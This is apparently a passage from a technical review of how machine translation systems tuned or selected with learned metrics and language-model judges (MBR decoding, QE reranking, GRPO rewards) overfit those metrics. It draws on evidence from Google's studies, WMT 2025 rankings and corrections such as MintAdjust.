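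MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 reduced major errors of meaning as well as style on English–German. Major errors from terms that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58, omissions from 18 to 7 and awkward style from 66 to 46.

Even so, some of these results show overoptimization. On English–German, decoding with YiSi raised the YiSi score from 85.3 to 86.0, and decoding with chrF raised the chrF score from 62.5 to 64.1, but the translators found both sets of translations worse than those from beam search. Decoding with BLEURT v0.2 improved the translations, but BLEURT also overrated them, scoring them above the human translation although their MQM penalty was more than four times as high.

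The translations selected with BLEURT were also very improbable under the model. If the log-probabilities are natural logarithms, a typical translation selected with BLEURT v0.2 was about 400,000 times less probable than the beam search output, and the human translation was about 800,000 times less probable than that selection. Translations selected with the lexical metrics and YiSi were close to beam search in probability, because the most common wording is most likely to match other samples. BLEURT can give a high score to rarer wording, which often makes a better translation but also means more unusual text that the metric may score incorrectly.

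The samples were good substitutes for references. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 candidates by BLEURT against a human reference, the MBR choice had a median rank of 8, compared with 181 for the beam search output. They also picked the candidate that scored best against one human reference and scored it against another. That candidate scored 0.774 or 0.779, depending on which reference they used to select it, while the MBR choice scored 0.789 and 0.790 against the same references. The remaining weakness was in how BLEURT scored translations.

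### Weak models and selection without comparison

The samples were good substitutes for reference translations only because the model was good. Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German experiment with a model a quarter of the size, and professional raters scored the results from 0 to 6.

| | BLEURT v0.2 score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, beam search | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| Large model, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
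| Small model, beam search | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| Small model, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 70.5 | 3.55 |

With the small model, BLEURT rose slightly while the human rating fell by 0.76. Bad candidates did more harm than bad pseudo-references. Choosing among the large model's samples, with the small model's samples as pseudo-references, gave a BLEURT score of 76.2. Choosing among the small model's samples, with the large model's as pseudo-references, gave 73.0.

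The researchers also reranked the large model's samples with two versions of COMET-QE. The human ratings were 4.05 and 3.44, both below beam search's, and some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. The researchers suggest this is because QE reranking lacks the "safety mechanism" of comparing the samples with each other.

### Higher temperature, higher BLEURT, worse translations

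Random sampling occasionally picks very improbable words. In an example from *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023), all but five of the 32,000 possible tokens had a probability below 2%, but together these improbable tokens accounted for 21.4%. Epsilon sampling excludes every token below a threshold ε:

$$p'(y)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}p(y)^{1/\tau} & p(y)\ge\varepsilon\\ 0 & p(y)<\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

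The temperature τ controls how often the remaining improbable tokens appear. If two tokens with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.04 remain, the second appears about once in 17 samples at τ = 1 and once in five at τ = 2.

The researchers compared six sampling settings, with 1,024 samples per sentence and BLEURT as the utility metric. They used stronger translation models than in the earlier study and had professional translators rate the translations in four language directions. The table shows epsilon sampling with ε = 0.02.

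| | BLEURT: beam | BLEURT: τ = 1 | BLEURT: τ = 2 | MQM: beam | MQM: τ = 1 | MQM: τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 74.4 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 1.36 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| English–Chinese | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 4.77 | 3.61 | 4.40 |
| German–English | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 1.43 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Chinese–English | 65.8 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 3.61 | 3.02 | 3.38 |

MBR decoding had a lower MQM penalty than beam search in all four directions with every sampling method, and epsilon sampling with τ = 1 did best. Raising τ to 2 made the translations worse in all four directions, erasing between half and about 70% of the improvement over beam search, even though the BLEURT score rose in three. Freitag and colleagues call this "reward over-fitting" and suggest that the more varied candidates were more likely to include a flawed translation that BLEURT scores too highly.

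This is unusually direct evidence of overoptimization, because the translation model, metric and number of samples stayed the same. If the researchers had chosen the temperature by BLEURT alone, they would have chosen wrongly for three of the four directions.

One example in the paper shows the kind of error that epsilon sampling avoided. The German source sentence means that a security service is monitoring the curfew. With nucleus sampling, another common method, BLEURT selected "A security guard keeps watch over the premises", which is fluent but omits the curfew. The word "premises" had a probability below 2%, so epsilon sampling could not have produced it at that point.

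### Gemini's translations and the metrics' preferences

By 2024 general-purpose language models were translating well without special training, and several learned metrics were available as utilities. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations of each source from Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used many metrics to select from these translations, then scored each resulting set with every metric.

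Translations selected with a reference-based metric ranked first on that metric and tended to rank high on related metrics too. Evaluating with a different metric is therefore not enough if the two have similar training data or architectures. Kovacs and colleagues found that learned metrics overestimated the quality of MBR translations relative to human ratings, even when the translations had been selected with a different learned metric.

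In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern with only 20 candidates per source from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized in translation. These are their English–Chinese scores, measured against human references. Lower is better for MetricX.

| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | MetricX-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
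| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

COMET and BLEURT each scored their own selections more than a point above the other's, which they scored slightly below greedy decoding. In the other three directions, all the learned metrics scored MBR decoding with either metric above greedy decoding. CometKiwi and xCOMET, which are related to COMET, also scored the COMET selections higher than greedy decoding. MetricX scored both sets of selections higher than greedy decoding, which could mean that they were better or that MetricX shares some of the other metrics' errors.

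Pombal and colleagues compared COMET scores with the human ratings from WMT 2024 and found that COMET overrated the translations of a system that had used it for MBR decoding. Language models used as judges had the same problem. On Chinese–English, selecting translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

### More fluent but less accurate

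Kovacs and colleagues then had raters mark errors under MQM in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Decoding with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and for some metrics and language pairs it was significantly worse. Fluency often improved while accuracy fell. In one example, a seller's answer of "not yet" became "out of stock", which is natural English and plausible from a seller but changes the meaning.

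This differs from the 2021 results, where decoding with BLEURT reduced both mistranslations and omissions. It also differs from the errors Amrhein and Sennrich found with COMET, where one digit or a few letters of a name were wrong. A reader who sees only the translation has no reason to doubt "out of stock".

Only one person rated each translation in the 2024 study, so no second rating offsets a rater's mistake or unusual strictness. The number of segments also limits what the comparison can detect. If the difference between two translations of a segment has a standard deviation of 4 MQM points, the average difference over 400 segments is uncertain by about 0.4 either way. The best improvement over beam search on English–German in 2023 was 0.32. The lack of a significant gain for one language pair is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The significant losses are stronger evidence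 that decoding with a single metric can make translations worse, though with many metrics and six language pairs, a few of these losses could be due to chance.

The baselines also differed, since the earlier studies compared MBR decoding with beam search and the 2024 study compared it with greedy decoding. The smaller number of samples is a less likely reason for the different results. In 2021, MBR decoding with only eight random candidates had beaten beam search in BLEURT on English–German, and fewer candidates also mean fewer errors that MBR decoding could select.

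### Do stronger models leave less to gain?

Gemini's greedy translations may already have been so good that selection could improve them only slightly, while the metric's errors remained. The earlier studies offer some support for this. On English–German, MBR decoding with random samples lowered the MQM penalty by 0.37 with BLEURT v0.2 in 2021, but by only 0.20 with the stronger model of 2023. However, MQM scores are hard to compare across studies. On the same German–English test set, beam search output scored 0.345 in 2021 and the stronger model's output scored 1.43 in 2023, so the later raters were probably much stricter.

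No later study appears to have used human raters to repeat the comparison of MBR and greedy decoding. The closest is *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025). It used Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and selected the best of 1,024 samples with the QE metric CometKiwi. Four bilingual annotators used ESA to rate English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100, with 50 segments for each model.

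| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The gain shrank as the models got better, which fits the hypothesis, but it didn't disappear. The baseline was a single random sample, which is usually worse than greedy decoding. Some of the gain probably came from avoiding bad samples, which greedy decoding also does. With only 50 segments, the gains of the two largest models could be partly due to chance.

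A very weak model is also a poor starting point, as Google's small model had shown. On English–Icelandic, which the Qwen models translated badly, Tan and colleagues found that scores on learned metrics kept rising with more candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ fell for all but the largest model. The selected translations often mixed in Chinese or other unrelated languages. Selection may therefore help most when a model can produce good translations but doesn't always do so.

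The metrics may also be unable to tell good translations apart. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took about 400 English texts from WMT 2025 and eight systems' translations of each into Chinese or Russian. They tested whether QE metrics could find the translation that humans had rated highest. On English–Chinese, the best metric succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and the rank correlation between metric scores and human ratings was at most 0.07.

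If this correlation held for the samples in MBR decoding, less than 1% of any gain in score would be a gain in quality, by the ρ² rule given earlier. The real figure could be higher, because MBR decoding uses reference-based metrics and the human ratings in this test contain errors. It could also be lower, because samples from one model tend to differ less in quality than translations from eight systems, which makes them harder to rank.

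### Errors that many samples share

The other hypothesis is that many samples contained the same fluent hallucination and raised each other's scores. As with copied source sentences, such an error can be selected even when most samples are correct. Suppose 60 of 100 samples give the seller's answer correctly, in wordings such as "not yet", "not so far" and "not at the moment", while 40 say "out of stock". Suppose also that the metric gives a pair of correct samples 0.75 on average because their wording differs, a pair of wrong ones 0.9 because they use the same phrase, and a mixed pair 0.6. The average score is then 0.6 · 0.75 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.69 for a correct sample and 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.72 for a wrong one, so MBR decoding selects "out of stock". Greedy decoding would start the answer with "not", the most probable first word, and translate it correctly.

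This invented example shows how selection could add an error that greedy decoding avoids. If the metric scored a correct answer against a wrong one at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the correct sample would win by 0.61 to 0.60. Agreement among samples is therefore most dangerous when the metric also penalizes the change of meaning too little.

To test this hypothesis, researchers could count how many of the 128 samples contain each accuracy error that the raters marked in the selected translation. If most of these errors were rare among the samples, the metric's failure to detect them would be a better explanation than agreement among the samples. Amrhein and Sennrich had noticed such failures with numbers and names.

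### Averaging the metrics' rankings

The remedy in the 2024 study was to select with several metrics at once. Averaging their scores directly would not work, because the metrics use different scales. Kovacs and colleagues therefore let each metric rank the candidates and chose the one with the best average rank over *K* metrics:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\min_{h\in H}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{rank}_k(h)$$

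If one translation ranks 1st, 40th and 35th on three metrics, its average rank is about 25. Another that ranks 4th, 6th and 5th averages 5 and wins, even though no metric ranked it first. A translation that exploits a fault in one metric is therefore unlikely to win unless the other metrics also rank it highly.

Human raters preferred the results of this method to greedy decoding and to decoding with a single metric. A likely reason is that the metrics' errors partly cancel. If each metric's error has variance σ² and any two errors correlate at *c*, the variance of the average error is

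$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)c\right)$$

In the earlier example, where a metric correlated with quality at 0.6, only 36% of a gain in score was a gain in quality. Averaging the scores of four such metrics would raise this share to 69% if their errors were independent, but only to 47% if the errors correlated at 0.5. Adding a metric with different faults therefore helps more than adding another version of the same one. Similar reasoning applies to averaging ranks, although the shares would differ.

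The human ratings show that the combination worked, but not that cancellation was the reason. An ensemble would also do better if it just contained one metric that suited the language pair. The method also takes a lot of computation, because with 128 samples each additional reference-based metric adds 16,384 comparisons per source. Kovacs and colleagues have released their data for every language pair, so other researchers can investigate some of these questions without paying for new ratings.

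Later work has also replaced the metrics with language models. For their WMT 2026 submission, Wu, Troshin and colleagues had a language model compare the candidates in pairs and kept the one with the most wins. In their test on the WMT 2025 translations, the best judges picked the top-rated translation 22% of the time for Chinese and 37% for Russian, much more often than the QE metrics did. But in the submission itself, Gemini 3.5 Flash judged a pool that included its own translations, and language models tend to favor output from models in their own family.

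Other researchers still evaluate translations with the metrics used to select them. In the translation experiments in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) tested thousands of ways of weighting the MBR score and evaluated them with the same four metrics they had used as utilities. Given the 2024 results, a higher score in such a test is weak evidence that a reader would prefer the translation.

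## The WMT competitions: automatic rankings against human rankings

The annual WMT shared task includes both systems tuned on metrics and systems not tuned for the task. Developers use their systems to translate new texts, the organizers score the translations with automatic metrics, and human annotators then rate many of the same translations. In 2024, Unbabel's Tower-v2-70B, which used learned metrics to choose among its own outputs, led the automatic ranking, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall in the human evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports the 2025 results in enough detail to show which metrics overrated which systems.

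### How the automatic ranking works

In 2025 the organizers had 60 systems to compare, too many for people to rate in full, so they first ranked the systems with a score called AutoRank. For most language pairs, AutoRank combines five metrics. Two are language models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, used with a method called GEMBA-ESA, in which the model reads the source and the translation and gives a score modeled on ESA. The other three are MetricX-24 and xCOMET, which also use a reference, and CometKiwi, which does not.

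The five metrics have different scales, so the organizers convert each system's average score $x_s$ on a metric into

$$z_s=\frac{x_s-\text{median}}{\text{maximum}-\text{25th percentile}}$$

They average these values over the metrics and rescale the result so that the best of *N* systems gets 1 and the worst gets *N*. Unlike an ordinary rank, AutoRank therefore shows how far apart the systems are. For Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, they used only chrF++, because nobody had established that the learned metrics work for it. Among the 35 systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest chrF++ score, 40.6, and the lowest score was 2.3. The system Algharb scored 38.6, so its AutoRank was 1 + 34 · (40.6 − 38.6)/(40.6 − 2.3), or 2.8.

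*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns about QE reranking and MBR decoding. The warning applies to AutoRank because systems that use these methods have already picked the outputs that metrics like AutoRank's overrate. Averaging five metrics helps only partly, because the learned metrics tend to give similar scores. The organizers added language-model judges to reduce this bias, but some participants had used one of those judges, GEMBA-ESA, as a reward.

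The organizers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate. They took the eight highest-ranked systems that met their limits on size and openness, then filled the list to about 18 with the highest-ranked of the rest. For all other systems, AutoRank became the official result. A system that the metrics underrated could therefore miss the human evaluation that might have corrected its rank.

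### Automatic and human ranks in 2025

Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in AutoRank for every human-evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Tencent trained it with GRPO, using the largest version of xCOMET and a GEMBA judge based on DeepSeek-V3 as rewards. In the human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, reaching the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT reached that group only for English–Italian, English–Korean and Czech–Ukrainian.

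The next table compares the two rankings for translation from English. It includes only machine systems that people also rated, 19 for Czech and 18 for each of the other languages. The first number is the automatic rank and the second is the human rank.

| System | Known use of metrics | Chinese | Czech | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | training reward | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 7 | 1 → 2 |
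| Algharb | MBR, QE | 4 → 1 | 9 → 10 | 7 → 2 | 8 → 7 |
| Wenyiil | MBR, QE | 2 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 4 | 6 → 3 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | 10 → 11 | 3 → 4 | 8 → 6 | 2 → 8 |
| Yolu | MBR | 6 → 14 | 8 → 12 | 13 → 17 | 11 → 13 |
| Laniqo | MBR, QE | 15 → 18 | 13 → 17 | 18 → 18 | 13 → 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 2 → 9 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 5 → 7 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 5 | 9 → 4 |
| Claude 4 | – | 12 → 3 | 15 → 8 | 12 → 8 | 12 → 5 |
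| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 13 → 5 | 6 → 3 | 9 → 8 | 10 → 6 |

Yolu lost places in all four languages. Laniqo lost places in three and was already last in the fourth. But Algharb and Wenyiil, which also used MBR decoding and QE, mostly kept or gained places. Algharb, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, had the highest human score of any system for Chinese. Choosing translations by metric can evidently produce very good ones, as it did in Google's studies with BLEURT. Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3 rose in all four languages, as one would expect if the metrics inflated their competitors' scores.

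Small differences in rank mean little. For Chinese, the annotators gave Gemini 83.8 points out of 100 and the top system 88.4, and two annotators' scores for the same translations correlated at only 0.23.

Two Cohere systems come closer to a before-and-after comparison. The organizers ran the standard Command A, while Cohere submitted CommandA-WMT, a version with further preference training, reasoning and MBR decoding. People rated both in eight language pairs. CommandA-WMT had the better AutoRank in all eight and the higher human score in six, including 82.6 against 76.4 for English–Czech. Its human score was slightly lower than Command A's for Czech–German and far lower for English–Egyptian Arabic.

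### The wrong kind of Arabic

The Egyptian Arabic results contain the largest disagreement between metrics and people.

| English–Egyptian Arabic | AutoRank | xCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 0.328 | 73.9 | 3.2 |
| CommandA-WMT | 4.1 | 0.311 | 75.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
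| Command A | 8.6 | 0.238 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian Arabic. They expect QE metrics to miss this, along with other output in the wrong language. But xCOMET had Egyptian references and still ranked these six systems in almost the reverse of the human order. Similarly, COMET-22 had penalized Russian output only slightly when the task was to translate into Ukrainian.

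The GEMBA-ESA prompt did give the judges the requested variety. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the three systems that people preferred, but only by about five to ten points, while the human scores differed by up to 74. Command A gave its highest score, 80.0, to Algharb. Naming the expected language in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will penalize the wrong one heavily enough.

This result also complicates the comparison between Cohere's two entries. CommandA-WMT may have lost 39 points because its extra training or its MBR decoding favored standard Arabic, and nobody has separated the two effects. If most samples are in standard Arabic, MBR decoding will usually select one of them even with a good metric.

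### Which metrics misplaced the tuned systems

In the published English–Czech scores, Laniqo has 0.608 on xCOMET, above Gemini's 0.574 and Claude 4's 0.522. The annotators gave Laniqo 66.1 points, Gemini 88.7 and Claude 79.6. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, ranked the three systems in the same order as the annotators, with scores of 69.9, 91.5 and 83.0.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale at the top of the ranking. Both judges scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, as people did, though Command A's margin was only 0.1 points. The other three metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, which put it first in AutoRank.

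The following rank correlations with the human scores were calculated from the published figures, both for all 19 systems and for the eight language models that the organizers ran themselves.

| English–Czech | Eight models run by the organizers | All 19 systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Command A as judge | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CometKiwi | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
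| xCOMET | 0.86 | 0.40 |

On the organizers' eight models, the learned metrics correlated well with human ratings. When the submitted systems are added, these correlations fall sharply, because many of those systems score much higher on the learned metrics than other systems of the same human-rated quality. The judges' correlations hardly change. These results cover only one language pair, for which the findings report no measure of agreement between annotators. The choice of systems also biases the comparison against the metrics, since a weak system was included only if it scored well on them.

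### Other reasons for a drop

Some of Shy-hunyuan-MT's decline would happen with any imperfect metric, because a system ranked first can only keep its place or fall. The two rankings are also based on different texts. Annotators rated only about half of the test data, and the organizers selected that half because the systems' translations of it differed most.

Document context could also make the automatic and human rankings differ. The metrics scored each paragraph of about 100 words on its own, while ESA annotators saw several paragraphs of a document together. A system that translated paragraph by paragraph could therefore lose points with annotators for names or pronouns that were inconsistent between paragraphs, which no metric could detect. Most metrics had also been shown to be reliable only on single sentences, not on paragraphs.

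The 2025 texts were harder than usual. For news, social media and speech, the organizers used a model that predicts translation difficulty from the source text and kept the most difficult documents. For speech, the source text was an automatic transcript with recognition errors. A translation that matched what the speaker had actually said could get lower metric scores for departing from the transcript, whereas annotators could watch the video.

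These conditions probably explain some individual changes in rank, but they don't explain the English–Czech pattern well. The two judges also scored paragraphs without document context, from the same difficult texts and faulty transcripts, yet they ranked the systems much as people did. Copied source text is also an unlikely cause. When the organizers replaced the first half of each reference with source text, CometKiwi's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.38, slightly below its average of 0.41 when they deleted that half.

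Human ratings can be wrong too. For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience found that annotators had missed nonexistent words, marked correct passages as errors and penalized some translations heavily just for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Gemini, GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation still ranked near the top in a second annotation of 40 documents. Of the 15 translations without any errors, Gemini produced 7, Shy-hunyuan-MT 5 and the human translators 3. Although Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on xCOMET and a judge, it was the best of the smaller, open systems in ten language pairs.

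### Correcting the tainted score

Pombal and colleagues, whose MBR experiments showed that metrics are biased toward outputs selected with them, call this problem metric interference. It occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to tune a system and to evaluate it, which makes the metric's scores correlate less well with human judgment. The researchers found this effect both when a metric was used to filter training data and when it was used to choose among outputs.

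Their correction, MintAdjust, predicts the tainted metric's score from the scores of other metrics and uses the prediction instead. If a translation's xCOMET score is higher than its scores on the other metrics predict, the adjusted score leaves out the excess.

A much simplified version for English–Czech fits a straight line to the organizers' eight models to predict a system's xCOMET score from the GPT-4.1 judge's score. For Laniqo it predicts 0.47 instead of the actual 0.61, which would move the system from second place on xCOMET to last. For Shy-hunyuan-MT it predicts 0.57 instead of 0.64, slightly below the prediction for Gemini. With a single predictor, the corrected ranking is the same as the judge's ranking, so combining several metrics is better.

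On the WMT 2024 data, MintAdjust ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs, especially among high-quality systems. It also did better than AutoRank. But it depends on the other metrics not sharing the errors of the metric it corrects. If a developer has tuned on both xCOMET and a judge, as Tencent did, predicting the xCOMET score from a similar judge could carry some of the inflation into the corrected score.

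### Human evaluation of every system in 2026

For 2026 the organizers stopped using metrics to decide which systems people would rate, as Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task*. They might still remove obviously bad outliers, according to WMT (2026). Annotators were to compare translations side by side, using the contrastive form of ESA, and would see fewer and fewer translations from the weaker systems as sampling continued. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper in the conference program with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

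This removes the metrics' influence on which systems people rate. Under the 2025 rules, Claude 4 came fairly close to being left out of the human evaluation for English–Czech. Its AutoRank was 9.0, and the best excluded system had about 10. Human raters then ranked Claude 4 eighth.

However, reference-based metrics face a new difficulty. The references for the 2026 evaluation task are machine translations that people have corrected or that a program has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). Such a reference probably keeps much of the wording of the system that produced it, so a metric could reward other systems for using similar wording.

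### Language models as judges

Developers are also replacing learned metrics with language-model judges. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) explain that Cohere prefers these judges to xCOMET and MetricX mainly because of evidence from WMT 2025 that the older metrics no longer agree well with people. They also tested several methods on Cohere's own ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages, counting how often each method correctly judged whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. A GEMBA-ESA judge based on GPT-5.4 was right 50.6% of the time, and 51.0% when it scored fluency and accuracy separately. xCOMET was right 44.9% of the time and spBLEU 43.7%.

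Their other reason is that good systems now make few serious errors on older tests. Annotators found a major error in 15.8% of one strong system's segments on the WMT 2024 texts and in 24.0% on those from 2026. For French and Portuguese, the 2024 figure was below 8%. With so few errors to detect, they argue, differences in xCOMET mostly reflect the metric's bias toward certain words. They still report xCOMET for the WMT 2024 texts and for long documents.

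The WMT 2025 evidence may make the learned metrics look worse than they are on ordinary translations. Wu and colleagues found that QE metrics could hardly distinguish the best of eight translations from the rest, but those translations came from the WMT 2025 systems, several of which had already optimized such metrics. This objection applies less to Cohere's own test if its translations came from systems not tuned on xCOMET. The judge still did better in that test, but by only about six percentage points.

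The order in which translations are presented can also bias LLM judges. When Wu and colleagues swapped the order of two translations, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict in about half of all comparisons, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 10% to 14%.

### Optimizing against a judge

Cohere also used a judge as a reward. It trained its model in five steps and scored the model after each one with GEMBA-ESA on the WMT 2025 texts, averaging the scores over 14 languages. Reinforcement learning against a judge left the average almost unchanged (80.1% before, 80.0% after). Accuracy improved, but quality fell in a few languages with little training data, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. A final round of preference training, aimed at the problem cases, raised the average to 81.8%.

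This shows that training passes on a judge's weaknesses, but it isn't overoptimization in the usual sense, because the judge's average score did not rise while quality fell. The WMT organizers had seen a similar weakness in 2025, when Command A, which Cohere had not optimized for Icelandic, scored the Icelandic human reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. The annotators rated the same reference about ten points above the best machine system.

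Cohere's final comparison has the problem that Pombal and colleagues describe. Judge models had filtered the model's training examples, found the errors for its preference pairs and supplied its reward. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave it 83.6 on the WMT 2026 texts, two points more than the best competing models in the comparison. Part of that lead may come from learning to produce what judges score highly. Human evaluation during development had found problems with tone, formality and idioms, and a judge that looks mainly for errors may miss some of these.

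Shy-hunyuan-MT provides weak evidence that a judge's bias can stay small. For English–Czech, people scored it between DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, neither of which Tencent had tuned. If the GPT-4.1 judge treated all three systems alike, the human scores would predict 89.5 for Shy-hunyuan-MT, and the judge gave it 89.4. Tencent had trained the system against a DeepSeek judge, so if the two judges shared a strong preference, GPT-4.1 should have scored it higher. In Egyptian Arabic, however, the judges greatly overrated the system, probably because they penalized standard Arabic too lightly.

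The same question arises when a judge chooses among finished translations, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did for UvA-MT, Wu and colleagues' submission to WMT 2026. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranked the systems in 21 language pairs with a judge based on GPT-4.1 mini. UvA-MT had an average rank of 5.0, fourth among the machine systems and just behind GPT 5.5 on its own, at 4.6. A high rank from one judge is poor evidence about a system whose translations were selected by another, so only human ratings can show whether UvA-MT deserves its rank.

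The same ranking suggests that judges may share a preference for human translations made by correcting machine output over those written from scratch. The corrected translations had an average rank of 1.3, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. In the two language pairs that had both kinds, Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese, the corrected translations came first and those written from scratch came 15th. Kim and colleagues suggest that the corrected translations may be more polished, or that a judge without a reference may penalize freer translations. If the second explanation is right, systems optimized against judges would drift toward translations that follow the source closely, whereas COMET rewards had encouraged loose paraphrases.

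Wu and colleagues' method would allow a direct test. For each text, a model first translates and then revises its translation seven times, and the judge picks from all eight versions. Annotators could rate the first version and the judge's choice side by side. If the judge strongly prefers its choice to the first version and the annotators don't, selection has exploited the judge.
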